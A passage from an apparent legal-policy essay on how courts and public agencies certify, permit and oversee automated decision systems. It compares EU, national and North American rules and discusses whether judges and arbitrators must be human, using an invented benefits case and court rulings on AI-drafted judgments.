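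The discrimination test also suits some systems better than others. Quiniou listed income and family situation among the details to remove, but a benefits system cannot work without them. He made an exception for systems under public control, which could use such data if an impact assessment showed that the data were necessary and if an AI officer oversaw the system, much as a data protection officer oversees personal data.

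Quiniou ruled out self-assessment as the only check, then weighed the alternatives. CEPEJ could assess systems itself, on the model of the Council's directorate for the quality of medicines. It would choose its own assessors and have more control over industry lobbying, and it could cover its costs from application fees. Approved private bodies have experience and could start sooner, but an optional certificate from them might attract fewer suppliers. Quiniou also objected to giving such bodies discretion over fundamental rights. He doubted that CE marking suited AI partly for this reason and partly because it is designed for finished products.

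He preferred a mixed approach in which the maker would begin with an impact assessment, approved bodies would check technical matters such as security, and CEPEJ would focus on human rights and discrimination.

Quiniou thought that learning systems needed continual checks. He proposed that an AI officer monitor the system, perhaps with the help of a plugin, a small rule-based program that tested whether the system still met the criteria. He also warned that if the plugin failed and a court went on using a system that no longer complied, both the certificate and the judgments that relied on the system would come into question. Continual checks still make sense even though many current systems do not learn from each case, because suppliers replace models so often that a certificate can soon describe a product no longer in use.

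CEPEJ changed course in 2022 and decided to write a support tool, which Quiniou and one other expert developed. The *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), a revision of a 2023 document, has 29 questions for court managers to answer before they buy or build a system, and again when they update it. A court can also ask bidders to fill it in during a tender. Some answers lead to advice to reconsider deploying the system, for instance if it makes decisions but cannot consistently give legal grounds for them. The tool does not produce a certificate, and nobody outside the court has to see the answers.

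The tool does not explain why CEPEJ gave up on certification. Staff, money and the arrival of the EU's own law may all have played a part, but that is a guess. The result is self-assessment, which Quiniou had considered too weak for courts on its own. The buyer now does it as well as the seller, which is an improvement because a court is not trying to sell the system. Still, the questions are lenient toward suppliers. An audit by the supplier is an acceptable answer to the question of whether anybody has audited the system for bias. For the question of whether the system is likely to give erroneous or misleading results, the suggested remedies include advice to users or explanations, and no error rate is required.

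### Courts that govern their own systems

Brazil's judiciary set its own binding rules in Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice issued in March 2025 for AI in the courts it supervises. Ferrari, a federal judge who helped to draft the resolution, describes it with Narang and Chien in *JudgeGPT* (2025). The resolution sorts systems into low, medium and high risk. Courts must audit high-risk systems periodically and document them from development to retirement, and they must register every system on a national platform called Sinapses. A human must review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision, and judges may not ask a generative model what the outcome should be. The resolution also forbids predicting reoffending from someone's personality.

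An arrangement like this avoids the risk that an outside certifier, such as a government regulator, could use its power over a court's tools to influence the court's judgments. The Council also knows the courts' work and has a central database of more than 337 million proceedings, so it could test a drafting tool on real files that a European notified body might struggle to obtain.

But the Brazilian judiciary develops, uses and polices its own systems. The state court in Rio de Janeiro built an assistant for drafting decisions, and other courts have similar tools. Each judge closes over 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, so the courts have a strong interest in the tools passing. The Council also has no authority over the Supreme Court, which uses a tool called MARIA to draft summaries of its opinions. Ferrari and colleagues show what the resolution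 requires, but not how it affects the quality of judgments.

### Unlawful until justified

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making high-risk systems unlawful by default. Before anyone used a system, its developer would have to prove to a licensing agency that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

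Licensing differs from the AI Act mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A licensing agency could reject the benefits supplier's system solely because the supplier had no figures for people with irregular earnings. Under the Act's internal control procedure, the supplier can sign its declaration and start selling, and a regulator then has to notice the gap and build a case against it.

Licensing takes time, however, and the delay also harms people. In the invented case, each year without the system means 5,520 more wrongful refusals for people with ordinary earnings and 2,520 fewer for seasonal workers. A licence limited to ordinary earnings would avoid both sets of extra refusals, but an agency that could only approve or reject the system outright would have to accept one of them.

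### For and against self-assessment

The best argument for letting suppliers check their own systems is that they know most about them. The Graz team found the confidence problem because it could examine the model itself, whereas an assessor reading the old documentation would have seen only a mediocre accuracy score. Outside assessors are also scarce. If every benefits and court system needed one while states were still designating notified bodies, some useful systems would wait for years. Mandatory outside assessment would also add to the cost of compliance, which falls hardest on small companies. The Commission originally estimated that cost at no more than €10,000 per company, but Niestadt reports that it now thinks several of its estimates were too low.

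A supplier that checks its own benefits system also wants to sell it. With most products, a company that checks its own work carelessly risks angering its customers. The customer for a benefits system is the agency, which saves money on every claim the system wrongly refuses. The people harmed by these mistakes did not choose the system and cannot switch to another. Neither the supplier nor the agency has a financial reason to look hard for wrongful refusals, and even an honest supplier can miss them because it doesn't understand the circumstances of some claimants, such as fruit pickers.

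The Commission proposed ending the duty to register systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk. Data protection authorities and civil society groups objected, and the final amendments kept the duty. Registration lets outsiders find out that a provider has made this judgment, but it does not verify that the judgment is correct.

Having notified bodies assess every system would not remove the conflict of interest either, because the supplier chooses its notified body, which has a business reason to be accommodating. The Act does limit shopping around by barring suppliers from applying to two bodies at once and requiring the bodies to inform one another of refusals. A certifier who looked only at documents could also miss what the Graz team found only when it ran the model.

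It seems more sensible for outsiders to do the part of the assessment that suppliers do worst, and for suppliers to do the rest. An independent body could have specialists decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims afresh, then compare their decisions with the system's. At half an hour per claim, this would take 500 hours, a small expense for a system that decides 100,000 claims a year. The sample would include about 60 seasonal workers. If the system wrongly refused half of them, anyone who sorted the errors by type of earnings would easily see the pattern. The agency could write such a test into its purchase contract now, without waiting for the Commission to use its power under Article 43.

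## Permission by law as the ground: rules that let a system decide alone

A benefits system could pass an independent test on 1,000 claims and still have no power to refuse anybody. Skill doesn't give people that power either. A retired judge could listen carefully to both sides of her neighbours' disputes and write better reasons than the local court. Because she no longer holds an office that the law created, the loser could ignore her ruling unless both sides had agreed to accept it.

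People can't switch to a different benefits agency, so they need some other way to influence how it decides, and in a democracy this is mainly legislation. If parliament has to permit automated refusals, its members must defend them in public. Testers can count wrongful refusals in the hypothetical benefits system, but whether fewer overall can justify far more among seasonal workers is a political choice. Legal permission also has limits that a claimant can enforce. If software may decide only claims that need no judgment, someone whose claim did need it can challenge the refusal without first proving that the result was wrong.

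Since July 2018, Swedish administrative law has allowed authorities to make decisions by automated procedure, under a provision that sets almost no conditions of its own. This permission covers bad systems as well as good ones. Legal permission is necessary, but how much it protects people depends on the conditions attached.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The article has three exceptions:

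- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. A benefits agency could realistically use only the second exception, permission by law, because a benefit isn't a contract and consent means little when someone needs the money.

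The first big dispute about Article 22 concerned who had made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the applicant a real explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people who never invoke it. The German court still had to decide whether a national exception allowed the scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

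This ruling matters for systems that draft decisions. An official who signs nearly every refusal the system proposes is drawing strongly on its output, so the signature probably doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. The case concerned two separate companies, so applying it within one agency is an inference, but it would be odd if an agency could avoid the rule by running the software itself.

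In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions against drivers. According to Dastra, a compliance software company, the decisions included deactivating accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without real human intervention.

### How much explanation people are owed

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company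 cannot use business secrecy to withhold the information from an authority or court, which must weigh secrecy against the person's interest in the information.

An agency can easily explain how different data would change any model's result, by changing an input and running the model again, but this explanation can be true and still hide the mistake. Suppose the annual income limit in the benefits case is $18,000. The agency could truthfully tell a fruit picker that the system would have accepted the claim if September's pay had been $1,500 instead of $4,000, without revealing that the system multiplied September's pay by twelve. The court's wording about the procedure "actually applied" should also require the agency to disclose the multiplication.

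### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Règlement omnibus numérique* (2025) proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions. The three exceptions would stay, but the change could matter in doubtful cases because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

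EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the member states' first compromise text, from February 2026, left the change out. The Council was discussing a second text in April. The package does not appear to have become law by early December, so the original Article 22 still applies.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely removes the general prohibition on letting a system decide alone, but keeps it for significant decisions that use sensitive data, according to the law firm Freshfields. People can still contest a decision and have a human intervene. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the regulator's draft guidance treats human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the decision takes effect.

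### Germany and France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose the outcome, such as whether to waive a repayment. It has a margin of assessment if the courts leave it to judge whether a vague legal term applies.

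Section 24 of the same Act would probably do more for fruit pickers. It requires an authority that uses automated equipment to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would have missed. If a claimant wrote on the form that she worked only at harvest, the agency could not ignore it. Social benefits come under a separate code, which imposes the same duty. That code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not expressly ban automating discretionary decisions.

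In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, considered a broader permission. Senators had objected that agencies would hand their rule-making power to algorithms. The Council upheld the law because it allowed software only to apply rules and criteria that the agency had defined in advance. The agency must also state that an algorithm made the decision and disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If disclosing them would reveal a protected secret, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who objects to a decision can make an administrative appeal, which the agency may not decide by algorithm alone. Decisions made only by algorithm may not use sensitive data.

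The Council added that the agency must control the system and its changes well enough to explain, clearly and in detail, how the system treated the person concerned. It concluded that an agency cannot base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The software may still change, as long as the agency checks and approves each change.

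### Finland's formal decision to deploy

Finnish agencies automated decisions for years without a general legal basis, and in 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax authority for this. Parliament passed general rules in February 2023, which took effect on 1 May. Existing systems had 18 months to comply, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*.

Section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already considered the parts that do. Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support* adds that the authority must draw up the processing rules itself, based on the law and "prior discretion". An authority may therefore settle some questions of judgment in advance for everyone, much as the US government did with its published grid for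 disability claims.

A companion law on information management regulates how authorities design, introduce and monitor these systems. An authority must formally decide to deploy a system before using it. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, publishes its deployment decisions with information about each procedure and its conditions. Critics can therefore read the decision and hold the authority responsible for it, which a supplier's update log doesn't allow. But PRH also notes that a draft approved by an officer doesn't count as automated decision-making under the Act, so a system stays outside these rules if officials sign every draft.

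If the benefits agency were Finnish, its system could lawfully add up twelve months of recorded pay and compare the total with a limit, since that takes no judgment. Estimating a year's income from one month does take judgment, because whether that month was typical depends on the person. The agency might try to settle that question in advance with a general rule, but the rule would have to follow the benefits statute. If the statute refers to what people actually earn, multiplying one month's pay by twelve breaches it, whether a computer or an official does the calculation.

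A careful agency would write a rule sending claims with uneven earnings to an official. Suppose this rule sent officials the claims of 5,000 of the 6,000 seasonal workers, and no one else's. The officials would wrongly refuse 8 per cent of them, or 400. The system would wrongly refuse 500 of the 1,000 seasonal workers it kept, plus the same 2,000 other claimants as before. The total would be 2,900, compared with 5,000 if the system decided every claim. The 1,000 seasonal claims left with the system needed individual consideration, so it arguably had no power to decide them, and its refusals of those claims could be challenged on that ground alone.

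The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* states that people learn when a system has decided their case and can apply for an administrative review of an automated refusal. Neither safeguard requires the agency to show that the system makes fewer mistakes than its officials.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government controls automation through an internal policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The policy covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone, so an official's signature does not exempt a system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the policy to systems that replace or assist judgment. A program that checks whether an applicant is 18, as the regulation clearly requires, is exempt. Canada's policy therefore largely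 exempts the simple programs that Germany and Finland permit.

The benefits system would be covered. If a statute had required the agency to multiply September's pay by twelve, a program that only did this might be exempt, but here the supplier chose the method.

The agency would then fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. An agency that scores at least 60 on precautions, or 80 per cent, has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

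Suppose the benefits system scores 90 for risk.

| | 59 points for precautions | 60 points for precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Score after any deduction | 90 | 76.5 |
| Percentage of 169 | 53% | 45% |
| Impact level | III | II |
| Who may make the final decision | Only a human | The system |

One extra point for precautions decides whether the system may refuse people on its own, as it would for any risk score from about 87 to 99. If officials spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000 claims, they would need about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time staff, so the agency has a strong reason to find the extra point. This is partly sensible, because precautions reduce risk, but an audit trail and a privacy assessment earn points without making the system any better at handling harvest pay.

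The instructions also tell agencies to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This rule is strict for precautions, because an agency gets no credit for what it can't show, but lenient for risks. An agency that had never studied how its system treats different clients could get a lower risk score than one that had looked and found a problem.

At least one outside expert must review a system at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. The agency must publish the review or a plain-language summary. Reviewers can include academics, other government experts and contractors. An agency must also test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results and give reasons when it refuses a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to the list of things to test and requiring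 agencies to record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system. Frequent overrides for one group, such as fruit pickers, could show a reviewer that the system handles their cases badly.

The Canadian directive assigns each system a level based on how much harm it could do, but sets no maximum error rate for any level. A witness who had worked on the directive told parliamentarians that agencies had looked for a standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed one (transcript on openparliament.ca). The directive doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, and as internal policy it cannot give the agency a legal power it lacks. The questionnaire does, however, include a question about whether the project needs new authority.

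### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies from the US budget office, OMB, takes a similar approach. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system that drafts benefit refusals would qualify, even if officials signed them.

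Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and seek feedback. According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had 365 days to document these practices, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of them. Agencies must make waivers public and report them to OMB.

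The memorandum requires more testing than the European statutes do, but the agency judges whether the results are good enough and can exempt itself from the test. It also binds only federal agencies, so it would not have directly covered Idaho, Arkansas or Michigan, which ran the benefits and fraud systems in the lawsuits described earlier.

| Rule | When software may decide alone | Protection for a refused person |
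|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | With a necessary contract, explicit consent, or a law that contains safeguards | Explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Germany, section 35a | Another law permits it and no discretion or margin of assessment exists | The authority must consider relevant facts the person supplies |
| France | The agency set the rules in advance, controls changes and can explain the result | An appeal that an algorithm alone may not decide |
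| Finland | Nothing is left that needs individual consideration, and the authority has formally decided to deploy | Notice and administrative review |
| Canada | Impact Levels I and II | Reasons for a refusal from Level II upwards, and information on how to challenge it |
| US memorandum | No general limit, but seven practices apply unless the agency waives them | Remedies or appeals |

### Fixed rules and learned models

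The German, French and Finnish laws work best where people wrote the rules before the first claim arrived. Nobody writes a learned model's rules this way. Its developers choose the data and the training method, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers. None of these numbers corresponds to a section of the benefits statute, so an agency could hardly adopt them as processing rules it had drawn up from the law. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher who studied the Finnish bill, described its scope as rule-based automation, and the transport agency Traficom states that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

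The French limit is easier to meet. Many models stop learning once their developers release them, so an agency that approved each new version could argue that the model never revises its own rules. The agency would still have to explain in detail how the model had treated a particular claimant. Showing which changes to the claimant's data would alter the result might satisfy the EU court, but probably not the Constitutional Council.

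A ban on learned models can also exclude the better system. The harvest-pay mistake is a rule set in advance that takes no judgment to apply. A model trained on enough fruit pickers' files might learn that September is unusual and wrongly refuse fewer of them, but Finnish law would not let the model decide. The best argument for the ban is that people can find a written rule, challenge it and correct it for everyone at once, whereas they can discover a model's mistakes only by checking its decisions. This is convincing if somebody reads the rules, but the public never had the chance to read those in Colorado's benefits system.

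Agencies can also combine the two kinds of software. Suppose a learned model reads scanned payslips and passes the figures to a program with fixed rules. If the model misreads $400 as $4,000, the program will follow its rules correctly and refuse the claim because of the model's mistake. An authority that took the Finnish conditions seriously would treat reading the payslip as part of the decision. It is less objectionable for a language model to draft rules that officials check line by line before adopting, because the agency then knows what it has adopted.

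Systems that use learned models to draft decisions are the hardest to fit within these rules. In Finland, section 53e doesn't apply to them if an officer approves the decision. But if the officer approves nearly everything unread, the *SCHUFA* reasoning suggests that Article 22 applies, and the agency then needs a law authorising the automated decision. Section 53e can't provide that authorisation because the model doesn't follow processing rules, so the agency may be acting unlawfully without knowing it.

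Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that AI systems can meet the principles of EU public law if the legal basis determines their capabilities in advance in some detail, and if decisions give detailed reasons, especially about the data used. For learned models, this is more promising than asking for the decision rules, because nobody wrote any. A statute could specify the type of claim the model may decide and the data it may use. It could also impose the error limits and independent checks that an agency might otherwise write into its purchase contract. Legislators would then choose which mistakes to tolerate, and testers would establish whether the system stayed within the limits.

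A statute that lets a system decide alone would have to cover updates to the system, and parliament couldn't vote on every new version. The statute could let an independent tester renew the permission for each version, as long as it fixed the limits that the tester applied.

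## The claim that a judge must be human, and whether the parties can waive it

Even if a legislature passed such a statute and the tester found that every version of the system stayed within the limits, some lawyers would still deny that the system could be a judge. They object to a machine deciding at all, whatever its error rate. If they are right, no test could qualify a machine to judge.

### Whether a tribunal has to consist of people

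Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in civil and criminal cases. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, notes that the article also implies unstated rights, such as the right to a reasoned judgment.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not expressly require a tribunal to consist of human beings. The argument that it must can draw on *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), a case about irregular judicial appointments. The European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal, by its nature, consists of judges chosen on merit, and that merit includes moral integrity as well as technical competence. Software might show competence in a test, but integrity means doing right despite some temptation to do otherwise, and a program is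 never tempted. On this view, a program cannot have integrity and so cannot be a tribunal, and a state that lets a program give the final judgment breaches Article 6.

The Iceland judgment only weakly supports the claim that software cannot be a judge. The Court was telling states how to choose among human candidates and was not asked about machines. Integrity may matter only because people can bribe or frighten human judges, in which case a program might serve the same purpose, provided nobody had bribed its supplier. The Court also lets administrative bodies that fall short of Article 6 make the first decision, as long as a court has full power to reconsider it afterwards. The benefits agency's automated refusals could therefore be lawful even if a tribunal has to be human. Whether a judge must be human matters most when software gives a judgment that no human judge could reopen.

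French law is more specific. Under Article 47 of the data protection act, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule dates from 1978. It would stop a French judge from basing a sentence on a reoffending score like the one in *Loomis*, but it would not stop a program from calculating the interest on an unpaid invoice, which involves no evaluation of personality.

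For other significant decisions, the same article forbids relying on automated processing alone, with exceptions. The sentence about courts is stricter because it does not contain the word "alone", so a judge who based a ruling even partly on a personality score might break it. France has in effect reserved judgments about a person's character for human beings.

### Reasons and predictions

A philosophical version of the objection would apply in any country. Afrouzi's 2024 article *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* describes two imaginary creatures that replace human judges. The Martian knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics, so it can predict word for word what a human judge would have written. The syntax monster makes the same prediction from patterns of words in earlier texts.

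Each creature orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can reply only that particles were arranged so that the court's printer would have produced this judgment, and the monster only that certain words tend to follow others. If a human judge offered nothing better, Afrouzi thinks it would be reasonable for Tom to chuckle and leave without paying. The argument runs as follows:

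1. In any desirable legal system, a decision must reach the right result on the basis of the right kind of reason.
2. A reason is of the right kind only if it addresses why the loser ought to pay, and not merely what brought the ruling about.
3. AI systems reach their outputs through correlations or causal inferences.
4. Correlations and causes do not address why the loser ought to pay.
5. AI decisions therefore lack something essential, even if they match a good human judge's word for word.

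The second step is persuasive. Suppose a fruit picker in the invented benefits case asks why the agency refused her, and it replies that she earned $48,000 when the limit is $18,000. That is false, but it is the right kind of answer because she can point to the mistake. She would have nothing to dispute if the agency told her only that claims like hers usually fail, though that may be true.

The third step is harder to defend. It does not obviously fit programs that apply written rules. The thought experiment cannot settle the question for language models, because Afrouzi stipulates that the monster does nothing except predict. Afrouzi also accepts that the way we choose to describe a creature's behaviour is no evidence of how it works. Describing a human judge as a set of firing neurons would not show that she has no reasons. A tester could investigate whether a model's stated reasons govern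 its rulings, for instance by changing the fact on which a reason depends and checking whether the ruling changes. Afrouzi would not accept this as an answer, because in the article's argument correlation is inherent in the technology, however advanced it becomes.

Critics say that a machine cannot be sincere or merciful because it has no beliefs or feelings. Volokh, who proposed the blind contest between software and judges, would evaluate only the written opinion. In his view, a system that explains convincingly why a defendant deserves leniency has done what we want from a merciful judge. His approach works better for mercy than for sincerity. A tenant who gets another month to pay is better off whether or not anyone felt sorry for him, but sincerity also protects other litigants, since a judge who believes her own reasons will probably follow them in the next case.

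### Someone to answer for the decision

When a court takes away somebody's home or liberty, it acts for the whole community against one person. That person can reasonably demand that someone stand behind the reasons and face consequences if the work was careless. Software can produce reasons, but it has taken no oath and has no career or conscience at stake. On this argument, if software decides alone, nobody has made the decision in the sense that matters to the person who lost.

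In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq concludes that a general right to a human decision-maker can't be based on accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, or harm to others. He accepts that the technical limits of prediction are a good reason to keep machines out of some decisions. For the rest, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

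Huq's right would give seasonal workers grounds to sue over a system that wrongly refuses half of them. A right to a human decision would help them sooner, because the officials make far fewer mistakes with their claims. Other claimants would do worse with an official. Whatever its moral basis, the right to a human decision is therefore useful as a way out for people the system serves badly, if they know it does.

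His proposal does less to meet the demand that someone answer for the decision. The officials who chose the system can answer for it, as Finnish authorities do when they sign a decision to deploy one, but they cannot claim to have considered the individual case. But litigants have less power to hold human judges to account than one might suppose, as a recent American case shows.

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge in his family court case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, she had denied five of his motions together because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said they had the heading, but not in capital letters, and inferred that software had read them and nobody had checked. US judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a judge who hands the whole decision to AI has not performed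 a judicial act.

The federal court dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on 12 August 2026. In the order, quoted in Berman's *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (2026), the court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute centred on a case before Parlade, and that nobody alleged that the events happened outside her chambers. The court did not decide whether she had used AI, and Berman found no fact in the decision supporting the accusation. The case was at least Phillips's tenth in federal court alleging misconduct connected with the state courts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

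Immunity protects the judge from paying damages but does not make the ruling valid, so an appeal court could still overturn a judgment written by software. However, the case weakens the argument that losing parties are owed a responsible person, because an American litigant cannot win damages from a judge even for a malicious decision. In practice, judges are held accountable through appeals and professional discipline. An appeal court can correct a decision made by software as easily as one made by a person, so only discipline depends on the first judge being human.

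### Judges who lean on AI

A South African judge used discipline in this way. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa heard an appeal from a father who had stopped paying his children's private school fees. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, had ordered that the children stay at the school while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers checked the authorities in that judgment and found about a dozen errors. Some citations led to unrelated cases, some quotations came from other judgments, and one case, cited in five paragraphs, does not exist. Both sides agreed that the errors were real and had not come from the mother's barrister.

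Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order because they thought it was correct, and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately that AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, though she did not find that the acting judge had used it. South Africa's constitution gives people the right to have a court, or another independent and impartial tribunal, decide their legal disputes. If she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied that right. She then decided the dispute again using real authorities, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

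Opperman's view that judges must be human does not bind later courts, because the majority did not join her and her remarks concerned facts she had not found to be true, but it is still the fullest judicial statement of that position. She relied on the judge's oath and on the purpose of giving reasons, which is to show the parties and the public why the judge decided the case that way. She found no reported case from Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had let AI decide the outcome. Judges there may generally use AI for research, summaries and drafting, provided that they check its output and take responsibility for the judgment.

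She also quoted a much harsher ruling from July 2026, in which India's Supreme Court declared that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fakes did not affect the result. That rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it punishes the winning party for the judge's carelessness. Applying it in *FJL v TGO* would have cancelled an order that all three appeal judges thought right, leaving two children unsure which school they would attend.

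Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, so anyone who objects to a machine's draft has to explain how it differs. One difference is that a clerk can be questioned, but checking matters with both. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes two American judges who withdrew opinions after an intern and a clerk had used generative AI and the judges had missed the invented citations. By contrast, Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that the British tax judge McNall disclosed his use of AI. He explained that the dispute was on paper, with no witnesses to assess, and that he alone had weighed the arguments.

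The parties had to take McNall's word for that. The law firm Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* concludes that such a right is difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. It suggests that a judgment is machine-made if the judge relied so heavily on the machine's output that the real consideration happened outside a judicial mind. This is close to the test that the EU's Court of Justice applied to credit scores in *SCHUFA*. But a lender's files may show how often it followed a score, while nobody can inspect a judge's mind. The South African errors came to light only because one side's lawyers audited the citations.

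### What the parties can agree to

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement to accept the decision, so courts will usually enforce an award without asking whether it was right. If two companies may ask a retired judge or an engineer to settle their dispute, it is hard to see why they may not ask a program. The main US statute, the Federal Arbitration Act, does not expressly require an arbitrator to be human. A party that knowingly agreed to a software arbitrator cannot easily object that it was entitled to a human one. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that people can give up their right to a court by agreeing to arbitration, as long as they do so freely, lawfully and unequivocally.

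Some countries don't let the parties waive the requirement for a human arbitrator. In French domestic arbitration, only a natural person can be an arbitrator. Since 2019 French law has also barred online arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data. If software plays any part, the service must tell the parties and get their express consent, but that consent does not allow software to replace the arbitrator.

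Another objection is that many people who sign an arbitration clause do not really consent to it. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had to accept arbitration by a sports tribunal in order to compete. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that she had had no real choice, so the arbitration had to provide the guarantees of Article 6, and that refusing her a public hearing had breached that article. A worker who must accept an AI arbitrator to get a job could make a similar argument.

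Parties cannot waive some rights, even when they agree freely and as equals. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries follow, requires arbitrators to treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case, and the parties cannot contract out of this. In 2013 a US federal appeals court held that an agreement cannot remove the courts' power to set aside awards on the statutory grounds, which include corruption and refusing to hear important evidence. Neither the Model Law's requirements nor these grounds include a right to a human arbitrator. Parties could therefore probably agree to a software arbitrator, but they could not give up their right to be heard. If the software ignored half of one side's evidence because it could not open the files, a court could set aside the award even if both sides had clearly consented to software.

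Software also makes an old problem with arbitration worse. Companies that arbitrate often can learn which human arbitrators tend to favour them, but only slowly. With software, a phone company could run a thousand old complaints through several systems in an afternoon and write the one that favours it most into its contracts. Its customers couldn't do the same. Volokh's suggestion that consumer and business groups endorse an arbitrator together would help, and so would a rule that consent counts only if it is given after a dispute has arisen, when the customer knows what is at stake.

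### Two AI arbitrators

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that arbitrators decide on documents alone. Bridget McCormack, who leads the AAA, used to be chief justice of Michigan. Her case for the system, as Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, presents it, is that it would make mistakes, as judges do, but would not have more cases than hours in the day. A dispute goes through these steps:

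1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system organises the documents and summarises each side's position.
3. The parties check the summary and can correct it.
4. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

The AAA says it developed the system using more than 1,500 past construction awards. Using these awards helps the system resemble the AAA's arbitrators, but it cannot show that the awards were right.

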